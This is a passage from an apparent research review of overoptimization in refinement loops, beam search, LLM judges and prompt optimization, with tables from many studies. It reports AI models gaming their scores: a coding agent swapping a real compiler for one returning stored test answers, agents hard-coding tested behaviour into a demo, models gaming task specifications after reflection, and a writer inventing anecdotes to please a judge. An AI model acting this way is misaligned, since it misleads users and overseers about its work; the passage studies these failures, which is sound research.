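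### Sequential against parallel sampling

Theory allows a loop to move further than independent sampling, but accuracy per unit of computation depends on the task and the selection rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, compared the two approaches with the same cap on output, four times the allowance for a single answer. One method had the model criticise its answer and rewrite it once. The other had it write three answers and then pick one. Two models ran both methods on mathematics and programming:

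| Model and task | One answer | One critique and rewrite | Three answers, model picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 60 mathematics problems | 46 | 48 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Next, 60 mathematics problems | 31 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 100 programming problems | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3-Next, 100 programming problems | 76 | 76 | 75 |

The methods differed in cost. On mathematics, DeepSeek's rewrites cost about 10 cents per problem, while writing three answers and picking one cost about 18 cents. Each method also ran only once per problem, so most of the differences in their results are too small to be reliable.

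The selection rule made a much larger difference. Across five models, letting each model pick among three programs produced 376 correct submissions out of 500. The models often failed to name a choice, and submitting the first program in those cases would have raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public test examples would have raised it to 453. All three totals come from the same programs, so a comparison of sequential and parallel methods can easily end up measuring the difference between selection rules instead.

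Revision can do more harm when a model acts on its environment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in simulated apps when it worked straight through, but 55 when it reviewed its own progress after every two turns.

Yang and colleagues use a simple formula to show when revision pays. If a fraction $p$ of first answers is correct, revision fixes a fraction $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction $d$ of the correct ones, then accuracy changes by

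$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

Revision raises accuracy only if $p$, the share of first answers that are correct, is below $r/(r+d)$. In Zhang's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model fixed 35% of its wrong answers ($r$) and spoiled 19% of its correct ones ($d$), which puts the threshold at about 65%. The model started at about 17% accuracy, so it gained a lot. With the same rates, a model that started at 80% would have lost accuracy.

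Telling the model whether its answer is correct lowers $d$ most reliably. With that feedback, the models that Tao and colleagues tested kept at least 97% of their correct answers on four-option questions. But they fixed only 17% to 41% of their wrong answers, and random guessing among the other three options would have fixed 33%. In *ReAPO*, where the model had to work out an answer instead of choosing from a short list, feedback of this kind made retries more efficient than independent attempts.

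McFadyen and colleagues also compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long run with splitting them among several shorter, independent runs. Splitting helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the models answered questions without tools. It helped least on tasks with a persistent environment, such as a software project, where each new run has to start the work again.

### Repeated selection in beam search

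Beam search selects among partial answers at every step instead of among complete ones. With a beam width of $k$, the program has the model write $k$ continuations of each of its $k$ partial answers, then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring of the $k^2$ candidates.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analysed what happens when the scores are noisy. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is correct and has a true quality $\Delta$ higher than the others, and every score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The luckiest of the $n-1$ wrong candidates then scores about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ above its true quality. This bonus reaches $\Delta$ when the number of candidates is

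$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If the quality gap equals the noise, $\hat n$ is 2.6. If the gap is 2.33 times the noise, $\hat n$ is about 16, the number of candidates at width 4, so a modest improvement in the scorer supports a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions do not imply their prediction that search beyond $\hat n$ makes the results worse. With independent noise of equal size, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct. If the share of correct candidates stays the same, choosing the top score from a larger pool cannot lower the chance of a correct choice at that step. As the pool grows, the winner's score overestimates its quality by a larger margin, but its expected quality does not fall. This is the regressional effect that Gao and colleagues described.

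In the experiments, wider search hurt performance when the scorer was poor. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. They scored partial solutions either by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model, or with a process reward model.

| Model | Change from width 1 to width 4, scored by perplexity (points) | Change with the process reward model (points) |
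|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Since independent noise cannot explain the losses, perplexity probably favoured bad steps, for instance fluent ones that added nothing to the solution.

Selecting at every step also allows much more optimization pressure than selecting once at the end. At width 4, the first step chooses among 16 continuations of the same prompt, and each later step can make a given continuation at most four times as likely. Over the maximum of 24 steps, the divergence can reach $\ln 16 + 23\ln 4$, or 34.7 nats. Best-of-16 generates about the same amount of text, but its divergence is at most 1.84 nats.

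A refinement loop that keeps its best draft after every round also selects repeatedly. If the judge's ratings vary at random, a draft rated too high by chance can stay in the lead until another draft beats its inflated score. Rating the leading draft again each round would remove this chance advantage, but not the judge's consistent errors.

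## Writing tasks: the judge's score against human judgement

No program can check whether an essay is moving, so the proxy reward on writing tasks is usually a language model's rating. The best available gold reward is a rating from people who read the same text. Pan and colleagues collected both ratings for every round of a refinement loop. Their experiment is the closest equivalent, for refinement loops, to the curves that Gao and colleagues drew for fixed reward models.

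### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both writer and judge, with a different system prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge criticised the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the writer used the criticism and scores to revise it. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and style, and the judge also gave an overall score.

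The researchers let the writer and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds of the conversation, which made four settings. They ran 23 essays in each setting, for a total of 92 runs and 460 rewritten essays per model.

The gold reward came from 23 native English speakers who had humanities degrees or taught humanities. They were hired for the study and first tested on essays of known quality. Three of them rated each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so none could reward an essay for improving on its previous draft.

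GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose far above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also scored the essays higher than the raters did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds and the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models are too few to tell.

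The gap also depended on the rubric item. For GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. On the other items, the raters' scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell towards the end.

### Two sample runs

The paper prints one complete run for each model, with the judge's marks. In these runs the judge marked originality as well as the four rubric items. The averages of the five marks are:

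| Version | GPT-3.5 run | GPT-4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Rewrite 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Rewrite 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Rewrite 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Rewrite 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Rewrite 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The GPT-3.5 essay is about a student who led a school choral speaking team. The first rewrite rephrased nearly all of it. Most later changes added general remarks about leadership to the end. In response to the judge's question about how exactly the student had won the team's trust, the writer added that the student now had "a more empathetic and inclusive approach".

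The GPT-4 essay, meant for a college application, began as general advice about happiness. The judge's feedback was to add personal anecdotes, so the writer made up a lonely semester at college and, one round later, a best friend called Lisa who was a lawyer. The depth score rose from 7 to 9 and then to 10. These details were invented, like the landlord's hours in the earlier example.

Human ratings would probably not catch this. The rubric rewards vivid detail but doesn't score whether it is true, and a rater who sees only one version can't know that Lisa first appeared in round three. The ratings are a good gold reward for how well an essay reads, but if the loop improves the prose by making things up, GPT-4's rising human scores may make it look better than it was. The judge's score had also reached its maximum in this run. If that was common, it would have helped the human scores catch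 up.

### The same judge without the history

As a control, a second copy of the judge scored every essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and the writer never saw its scores. For GPT-3.5, this offline judge's scores stayed close to the human raters' scores. Both judges used the same model and rubric on the same essays, so the first judge's inflated scores must have come from the conversation that preceded them.

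A fixed reward model can't behave like this, because it always gives the same text the same score. In the essay loop the score also depends on the history. Write $r(y, h)$ for the judge's average score for essay $y$ after history $h$, and $r(y)$ for its average score without any history. The original essay $y_0$ has no history, so the rise in the judge's score by round $t$ is

$$r(y_t, h_t) - r(y_0) = \big[r(y_t) - r(y_0)\big] + \big[r(y_t, h_t) - r(y_t)\big].$$

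The first bracketed term is the effect of changing the essay, and the second is drift in the judge. GPT-3.5's offline scores tracked the human scores, so most of the gap between the judge and the raters was due to drift.

The ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ applies only to the first bracket, because its proof assumes the score is a fixed property of the answer. Drift can raise a score to the top of the scale even when the answers don't change. A best-of-n equivalent calculated from the scores inside the loop would count drift as optimization pressure. Researchers can avoid this by having the judge score the final answers and the base-policy drafts afresh, without seeing the history of either.

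In the GPT-3.5 sample run, the score changed while the essay stayed the same. The writer was instructed to edit the essay "instead of just copying it", but rewrite 3 is identical to rewrite 2. The judge repeated most of its previous review, added two new complaints, and lowered the mark for depth from 9 to 8 and for detail from 9 to 7. This could be chance, because the judge's answers had some randomness, but it shows that a single mark from a judge is weak evidence about the text.

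### Does the shared history matter?

The gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. The amount of history can't be the whole explanation, because when the numbers differed, one role saw more rounds than either role did in the one-round setting, where the gap was still clear.

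Pan and colleagues conclude that shared history is what matters, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for drift. Each setting had only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not establish that the two gaps differ.

Their explanation is that the writer and judge are the same model and so are susceptible to the same shortcuts, which moves the loop towards essays that both misjudge. But the offline judge was also the same model, and it did not make the same mistake. Shared weights may contribute, but for GPT-3.5 the problem also depended on the history.

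A larger experiment with newer judges confirms that context alone can move a score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a randomly chosen previous score below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed.

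On one creative-writing text, the note cut GPT-4.1's probability of awarding a 5 from 93% to almost zero. A note giving a previous score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one giving 3.9, so the note's presence seems to have mattered more than the number in it. On a summarization task, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note did not reduce the effect, and asking it to reason step by step increased it.

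All the previous scores were low, so Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test whether history can inflate a rating. A pull towards earlier scores would also slow any rise in a judge's scores, so anchoring by itself does not explain the essay curves. Another possible cause is a bias towards scoring revised text higher. In *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a system that writes market reports, the reviewer receives all its earlier reviews and the writer's account of how it dealt with each complaint. The loop ends when the reviewer gives 10 out of 10 for both clarity and layout, or after four rounds. This information could lead the reviewer to raise its marks whether or not the report has improved. Koshkin and colleagues also had a model compare reports in pairs, and the results had a correlation of 0.6 with expert ratings.

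Drift may also affect the next draft. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that giving an AI reviewer a score in advance changed the reasons in its review as well as its final score. In a refinement loop, the writer uses such reasons to revise the draft.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

A judge's score can diverge from human judgement even when the model doesn't see a long history of earlier rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran loops of up to ten rounds in which the model saw only the latest draft or feedback. They define self-bias as the model's average score for its own output minus that output's true average score.

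The paper's main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Scores run from −25, for a sentence with many serious errors, to 0, for a perfect one. The model scored each rewrite itself, and a program kept the rewrite only if the score had gone up. One graduate student marked 50 of the Yoruba translations at the start and again after ten rounds.

| Model | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 | Model's own score, start | Model's own score, round 10 |
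|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

All three models ended up rating their translations as almost perfect, while the human scores barely moved. One translation should have said that four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4's first version described four rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two rewrites later, the translation still referred to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

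This is ordinary overoptimization of a faulty score, but the acceptance rule causes part of the growth in self-bias. Suppose a first draft and ten rewrites are all equally good, and the judge's errors are random and average zero. The highest score will be about 1.6 standard deviations too high.

Xu and colleagues found the same growth in self-bias without refinement. They had three smaller models translate each sentence several times and choose the best translation by their own judgement. For Llama-2-7B, self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. Such an increase can occur without a model's bias towards its own writing getting stronger. Still, noise that averages zero cannot explain the table's starting scores, because GPT-4 overrated its translations by about 8 points before any selection.

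*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared rewriting with and without a judge that had to approve each rewrite. Without the judge, the ninth rewrite beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons, and the answers grew wordier. With the judge, the fourth rewrite beat the original every time. But a loop that keeps only what one judge prefers will score well with any judge that has similar tastes, so this result is weak evidence of what people would think.

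To test for a preference without selection, Xu and colleagues asked each model to rephrase, in its own style, 100 translations from a separate translation system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After rephrasing, self-bias rose for all three models. The gold reward in this test was BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. Rephrasing can move a sentence away from the reference wording without changing its meaning, so some of the apparent loss of quality may come from the metric.

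Some of the gold rewards in this study are much stronger than others. Most of the translation curves rely on BLEURT, and the human check covers one language and one rater. The firmest evidence comes from a task that required the model to use about 30 given words in a text, because a program can check exactly which words are there. GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, after which it improved little. Its estimate of its own progress had risen much faster than its actual progress.

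According to another automatic metric, the translations also became more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, though they were no more accurate. Someone who can't read Yoruba will find a mistranslation harder to spot if it is fluent.

Better feedback raised accuracy. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-critique with a program that compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of the errors, but not how to correct them. BLEURT scores then rose consistently over five rounds, and GPT-4 translated the sentence about mice almost correctly after two rewrites. The method isn't practical because the program needs a correct translation to begin with. The program also used the same reference as BLEURT, which made higher scores more likely. Still, the result suggests that the models could correct many of their errors once they were told where they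 were.

Larger models may be less affected. Self-bias in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 stopped growing after about five rounds, while it kept rising in the two smaller versions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and Liu, 2025) found that models also become overconfident as they repeatedly revise their answers. Recalibrating the model's confidence after every round worked better than doing it once at the start or the end.

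### Engagement and toxicity

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly refined tweets to make them more engaging and, as a side effect, also made them more toxic. The researchers used simulated humans instead of real readers.

This does not show that the engagement score was wrong, since toxic tweets may well attract more attention. The problem is that the score leaves out something the account's owner cares about. If the owner values engagement minus $c$ times toxicity, the loop does harm when

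$$c \times (\text{rise in toxicity}) > \text{rise in engagement}.$$

Whether this counts as overoptimization therefore depends on $c$, which describes the owner rather than the loop. The experiment supports the claim that refining for one goal can damage another. Because the readers were simulated, it doesn't show how much real engagement the tweets gained, or whether real readers would have found them as toxic.

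A separate judge would not solve this, because the tweets could still become more toxic even if the judge scored engagement perfectly, had not seen earlier drafts, and had no bias toward the writer's style.

### Newer models and separate judges

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long outdated, and there are few newer experiments of this kind. Nobody seems to have repeated the essay study with current models and human ratings at every round. The closest experiment is in *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents for nine inventions and revised them over several rounds. A separately run judge scored each draft five times on five qualities, from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores. The writing model saw the judge's report in half of the loops, while in the rest the prompt only asked it to revise and improve the draft.

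| Reasoning setting | First draft | Round 4 without the report | Round 4 with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

Revision without the judge's report produced 70% of the improvement at the Instant setting and 51% at the Extra-High setting. Scores tended to level off without the report but kept rising with it. The judge evaluated each draft independently, so drift from a shared history is unlikely to explain this pattern.

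A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts. The attorney's and judge's overall scores correlated at a respectable 0.72, but the judge's were 1.85 points higher. The agreement came from two of the five qualities.

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
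| Filing readiness | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to legal challenge | 0.04 | +1.58 |

For the last three qualities, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The judge's score therefore gives a refinement loop a reasonable signal for improving the figures, but hardly any for producing a patent that would survive examination. With only 22 drafts, the weaker correlations are imprecise. The comparison also measures agreement across drafts, not whether the attorney's score rises with the judge's from round to round. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher judge score means a better patent.

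Studies of scientific papers often check one AI reviewer against another. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system revised 30 papers in response to an AI reviewer, and the average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each. A second AI reviewer also scored the revised papers higher. *AppliedScientist* takes this as evidence that the revisions improved the papers and didn't just optimize them towards one reviewer. Part of the 1.16-point gain may come from picking each paper's best-scoring revision.

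The second reviewer is also a weaker check than it looks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If each AI reviewer has that correlation with the human scores, holding the human scores fixed leaves a correlation of about 0.48 between the AI reviewers, so human scores account for almost none of their agreement. Some of that agreement could be about real quality that the human reviewers missed, but at least some of it is about style, because the same paper found that AI scores also rose after purely cosmetic rewriting.

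AI reviewers can also share a bias against some kinds of paper. *LLM-REVal* (2025) put papers through up to six rounds of AI review and revision. Most of the human-written papers that still had low scores after the last round were about risks or limitations, even though experts had rated such papers about as highly as comparable papers on new methods. More rounds will not bring such a judge's scores closer to the experts' ratings, and the easiest way to raise a paper's score might be to play down the risks.

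*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had readers compare scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. Readers tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the original for a substantial share of the texts. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some readers clearly favoured the human texts and others the model's. A gold reward based on a single rater, such as the student who marked the translations or the attorney who marked the patents, can therefore depend heavily on who that rater is.

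Separate judges may be more reliable when they answer narrow questions. Like the benchmark from Lee and colleagues, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores reports against a list of specific criteria. Two of its authors checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with at least 95% of them, both before and after revision, so changes to the text did not seem to mislead the judge. But all 60 verdicts concerned criteria that the judge had marked as met in the first report and broken in the second. The check therefore could not have found the error that a loop exploiting its judge would produce, where the judge marks a fault as fixed when it is still there.

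## Loops scored by tests and loops that revise prompts

A test suite gives the same code the same score no matter how many drafts came before it, so a refinement loop scored by tests avoids the drift that inflated GPT-3.5's essay marks. The ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ therefore covers the whole rise in the loop's score. A test suite's errors come mainly from the cases it omits. If every test of a sorting function uses a list with no repeated numbers, a function that drops duplicates will pass. Researchers can write more tests, hide them from the loop, and use the results as the gold reward.

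### Repairing software against generated tests

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) ran a loop on 449 reported problems in open-source Python projects. One system wrote a fix for each problem, and another wrote a test based on the report. If the fix failed the test, a model made revisions for up to 15 rounds. The gold reward came from the projects' own tests, including hidden ones for the reported problem.

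One bug report described a web page that displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The first fix failed the generated test. The revised fix passed by converting each value to JSON, but it displayed an empty field for any value that JSON can't represent. Only the hidden test included such a value.

| Model | Fixes | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the projects' tests |
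|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempts | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Added by the loop | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | First attempts | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | Added by the loop | 22 | 13 (59%) |

Claude's loop produced eight fixes that passed the projects' tests, but one of those problems already had a working fix, and the loop broke two other working fixes, so the net gain was five. The loop does not account for all of the high failure rates, because it ran only on problems where the first fix had failed, and these were probably harder. The model could also rewrite the generated test, and did so in four of Claude's 22 cases, so the proxy was not entirely constant.

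Ahmed and colleagues then hid the test and told the model only whether its code had passed. With Claude, fixes that newly passed the generated test fell from 22 to 14, and those that also passed the projects' tests fell from 8 to 6. Less feedback reduced the pressure on the proxy, but the numbers are too small to show that less feedback improved the share of good fixes.

The design of the system may matter more. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) measured how often fixes passed a system's own test but failed the real ones. The rate was 17% to 26% for SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, and 4% to 5% for Agentless, which follows a set sequence.

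### Hidden tests that combine features

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine the same features, so a correct program passes both sets. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query.

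The agents passed nearly all the visible tests with each of three search methods: refining a single program and returning the last version, keeping the version with the best visible score, and searching a tree of versions. With Claude Code, the hidden pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points below the visible one under all three. Keeping the best version produced the largest gap for Codex, but tree search produced the largest gap for OpenCode, so neither method consistently had the smaller gap.

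One run clearly shows overoptimization through selection. Tree search had found a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then replaced the compiler with a program that returned stored answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together.

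Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap after each search step. The typical gap never closed, and it tended to grow late in the search when the loop refined a single program or searched a tree. They treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but a growing gap does not show that the gold reward has stalled or fallen. If the visible pass rate rises from 50% to 100% while the hidden rate rises from 40% to 60%, the gap grows by 30 points even though the program has improved. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking.

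Some of the gap also reflects how hard the hidden tests are. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. If missing tests were the only problem, adding them should have narrowed the gap on every task.

Large programs had the worst gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Thinner test coverage may be part of the reason. The shortest and longest programs averaged almost the same number of visible tests (53 and 54), so the shortest had roughly one test per 100 lines and the longest had one per 840.

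### What correct tests leave out

A loop can also pass correct tests without delivering what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a table for web pages as a reusable library. In a demo application, 222 tests checked the table's behaviour, and a faithful copy would pass them all. The agents could execute the tests in 12 of the 18 runs, but they never saw the test code.

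The six runs without the tests scored between 148 and 189. One agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it scored 161. The other 11 agents with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those runs the agent had built some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo, leaving the library's version unused or missing. This happened in none of the runs without the tests. In one of the seven, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

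The tests did not check whether the demo's behaviour came from the library. Access to the tests helped the agents fix behaviours that the other runs had missed, which improved the demo, but it also often led them to damage the library.

Instructions may help with some models. When the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", all three Claude runs kept the library in use, but both GPT runs that used the tests bypassed it. With only three runs per model and prompt, chance could explain some of this. Three runs per model without the tests are also far too few to estimate a best-of-n equivalent.

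### Benchmark scores and luck

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of cases, so an answer can also do well by luck. The information bound from Russo and Zou limits how much a loop can exploit this. If each of $n$ cases is scored from 0 to 1, the $\sigma$ of their average is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. On average, the benchmark therefore overstates the quality of the loop's final answer by at most

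$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}},$$

where $I$ is the information about the sampled cases that reaches the answer.

Suppose an agent submits 50 machine-learning models and learns how many of 5,000 validation cases each one gets right. Each model has 5,001 possible scores, so the feedback could carry up to 426 nats of information, and the bound on overfitting is 21 percentage points. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told their agent only whether each submission beat the best so far. The first seven improvements can occur in about 14 million ways, which is 16.5 nats, so the bound falls to 4.1 points.

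Across eight tasks, Claude-based agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores. Bertran and colleagues made the agents overfit by giving them the validation data and telling them to maximize the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

A loop can more easily improve its score by luck when the score comes from a small sample. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent developed methods for predicting a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw only the prediction error for six models. Over 34 versions, that error (the proxy) fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error for a seventh, hidden model (the gold reward) rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

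Luck also affects which version a loop returns. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with agents in machine-learning competitions, where choosing the final entry by its hidden test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. The gain from better validation would probably be smaller, because choosing by hidden test score also favors entries that got lucky on that test.

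### Reflection compared with independent attempts

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, compared a loop directly with repeated sampling. In the loop, the model saw its reward after each attempt at a task, reflected on how to do better, and tried again with its earlier attempts in the prompt. Reflection led all four models to game the task's specification, earning a high reward without doing what the user wanted.

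On one task, GPT-4o-mini did this in 2% of 512 loops but in none of 10,240 independent attempts. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

These figures give a rough best-of-n equivalent. GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in none of 10,240 attempts, so its true rate per attempt is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Independent sampling would therefore need about 70 attempts or more to reach a 2% chance of at least one case. A model that games the task in 1% of single attempts would need about 350 to reach 97%.

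The tasks gave a high reward only for gaming, and the loop continued until the model earned one or ran out of attempts. The results therefore don't show how often reflection has this effect when an honest solution would also earn a high reward. On software tasks, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that letting models submit several times with feedback raised the ordinary pass rate from 80% to 83%, and the pass rate on tests that contradicted the specification from 33% to 38%.

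### Loops that revise a standing prompt

A loop can also revise a standing prompt, which a model will follow for many later requests. This is called prompt optimization. Typically, a model proposes a change, a program scores the new prompt on a set of cases, and the loop keeps the change if the score rises.

The landlord's loop put invented hours for the water shut-off in only one notice, but if a letting agency's loop added "always give exact hours" to its standing prompt, every later notice could contain invented hours. Scoring each prompt on many cases averages out some of the random variation in the scores, but not a preference that the judge applies to every case.

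Held-out cases show how much of a prompt's gain was luck. The results vary widely:

- *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an average gain of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases for 17 revised prompts.
- *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt. On 500 tasks about other topics, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24.
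- In *SPLICE* (2026), one prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on validation cases but only 0.1 on test cases.
- *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes gains of five to seven points on 20 medical consultations that did not appear on 47 others.

Hidden tests stop being a gold reward once the loop starts using them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides 30% to 60% of its tests while a model revises an agent's prompt. In production, however, any hidden test the agent fails becomes visible for the next revision and joins the proxy reward.

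An exploit can also go undetected on held-out cases if the same judge scores them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes prompt optimization for contract review and compliance checking. In one loop, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The loop revised the prompt so that every explanation used the judge's favoured vocabulary. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The same vocabulary would probably have raised the score on held-out cases too.

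This was a single run on an internal system. The suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each. The two percentages can't both come from one suite of that size, so the pass rates probably cover different numbers of cases. The rise was large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Wahi's best evidence that a gain carried over to new cases has a similar weakness. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for revision and by 10.5 on the 19 held out. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and a language model judged both groups.

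Keeping a prompt short does not guarantee safety. Bertran and colleagues had a fresh agent rebuild models from short written descriptions, and the gains that came from exploiting the validation data disappeared. A short description can't capture the quirks of thousands of individual cases, but it can include an instruction to use phrases that a judge scores highly.

A mechanical score can also fail. Another of Wahi's loops revised a judge's prompt and scored each version by the judge's average error against reference ratings. One revision deleted the entire scoring rubric. The program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded each rating as 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected that prompt as the best.

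### Why distance does not rank methods

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares three ways of optimizing a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its answers, and revising its prompt. The paper uses calculations and published results, with no new model experiments.

A method can move further from the base policy than another and still be less vulnerable to a faulty score. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all with a gold reward of zero, where the proxy wrongly gives the second answer one point.

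| Policy | Probabilities of the three answers | Divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Distant policy | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Nearby policy | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The distant policy moves about 20 times as far as the nearby one, but away from the overrated answer. It lowers the proxy score, so a procedure that optimizes the proxy would never choose it.

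Wahi's second example does not have this problem. It has five possible answers, and a stand-in for a prompt can shift the probabilities among them only in a fixed direction and by a limited amount. Optimizing a proxy that overrates two rare, poor answers moves the policy 1.22 nats and raises the gold reward from 0.31 to 0.60. Optimizing another proxy, which overrates the most common answer even though it is worthless, moves the policy only 0.44 nats but lowers the gold reward to 0.04.

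The prompt's limited range protects against the first proxy, which overrates rare answers. Best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 0.68 with eight drafts, but its reward falls towards 0.10 as n grows and it selects those rare answers more often. The prompt's limited range does not protect against the second proxy, whose error is already common in the base policy. How vulnerable a method is therefore depends on which answers the proxy overrates and how easily the method can reach them.

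Wahi proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's largest possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. The proof doesn't show which errors a real search will find, and Wahi does not assume that retraining can reproduce everything a prompt can do.

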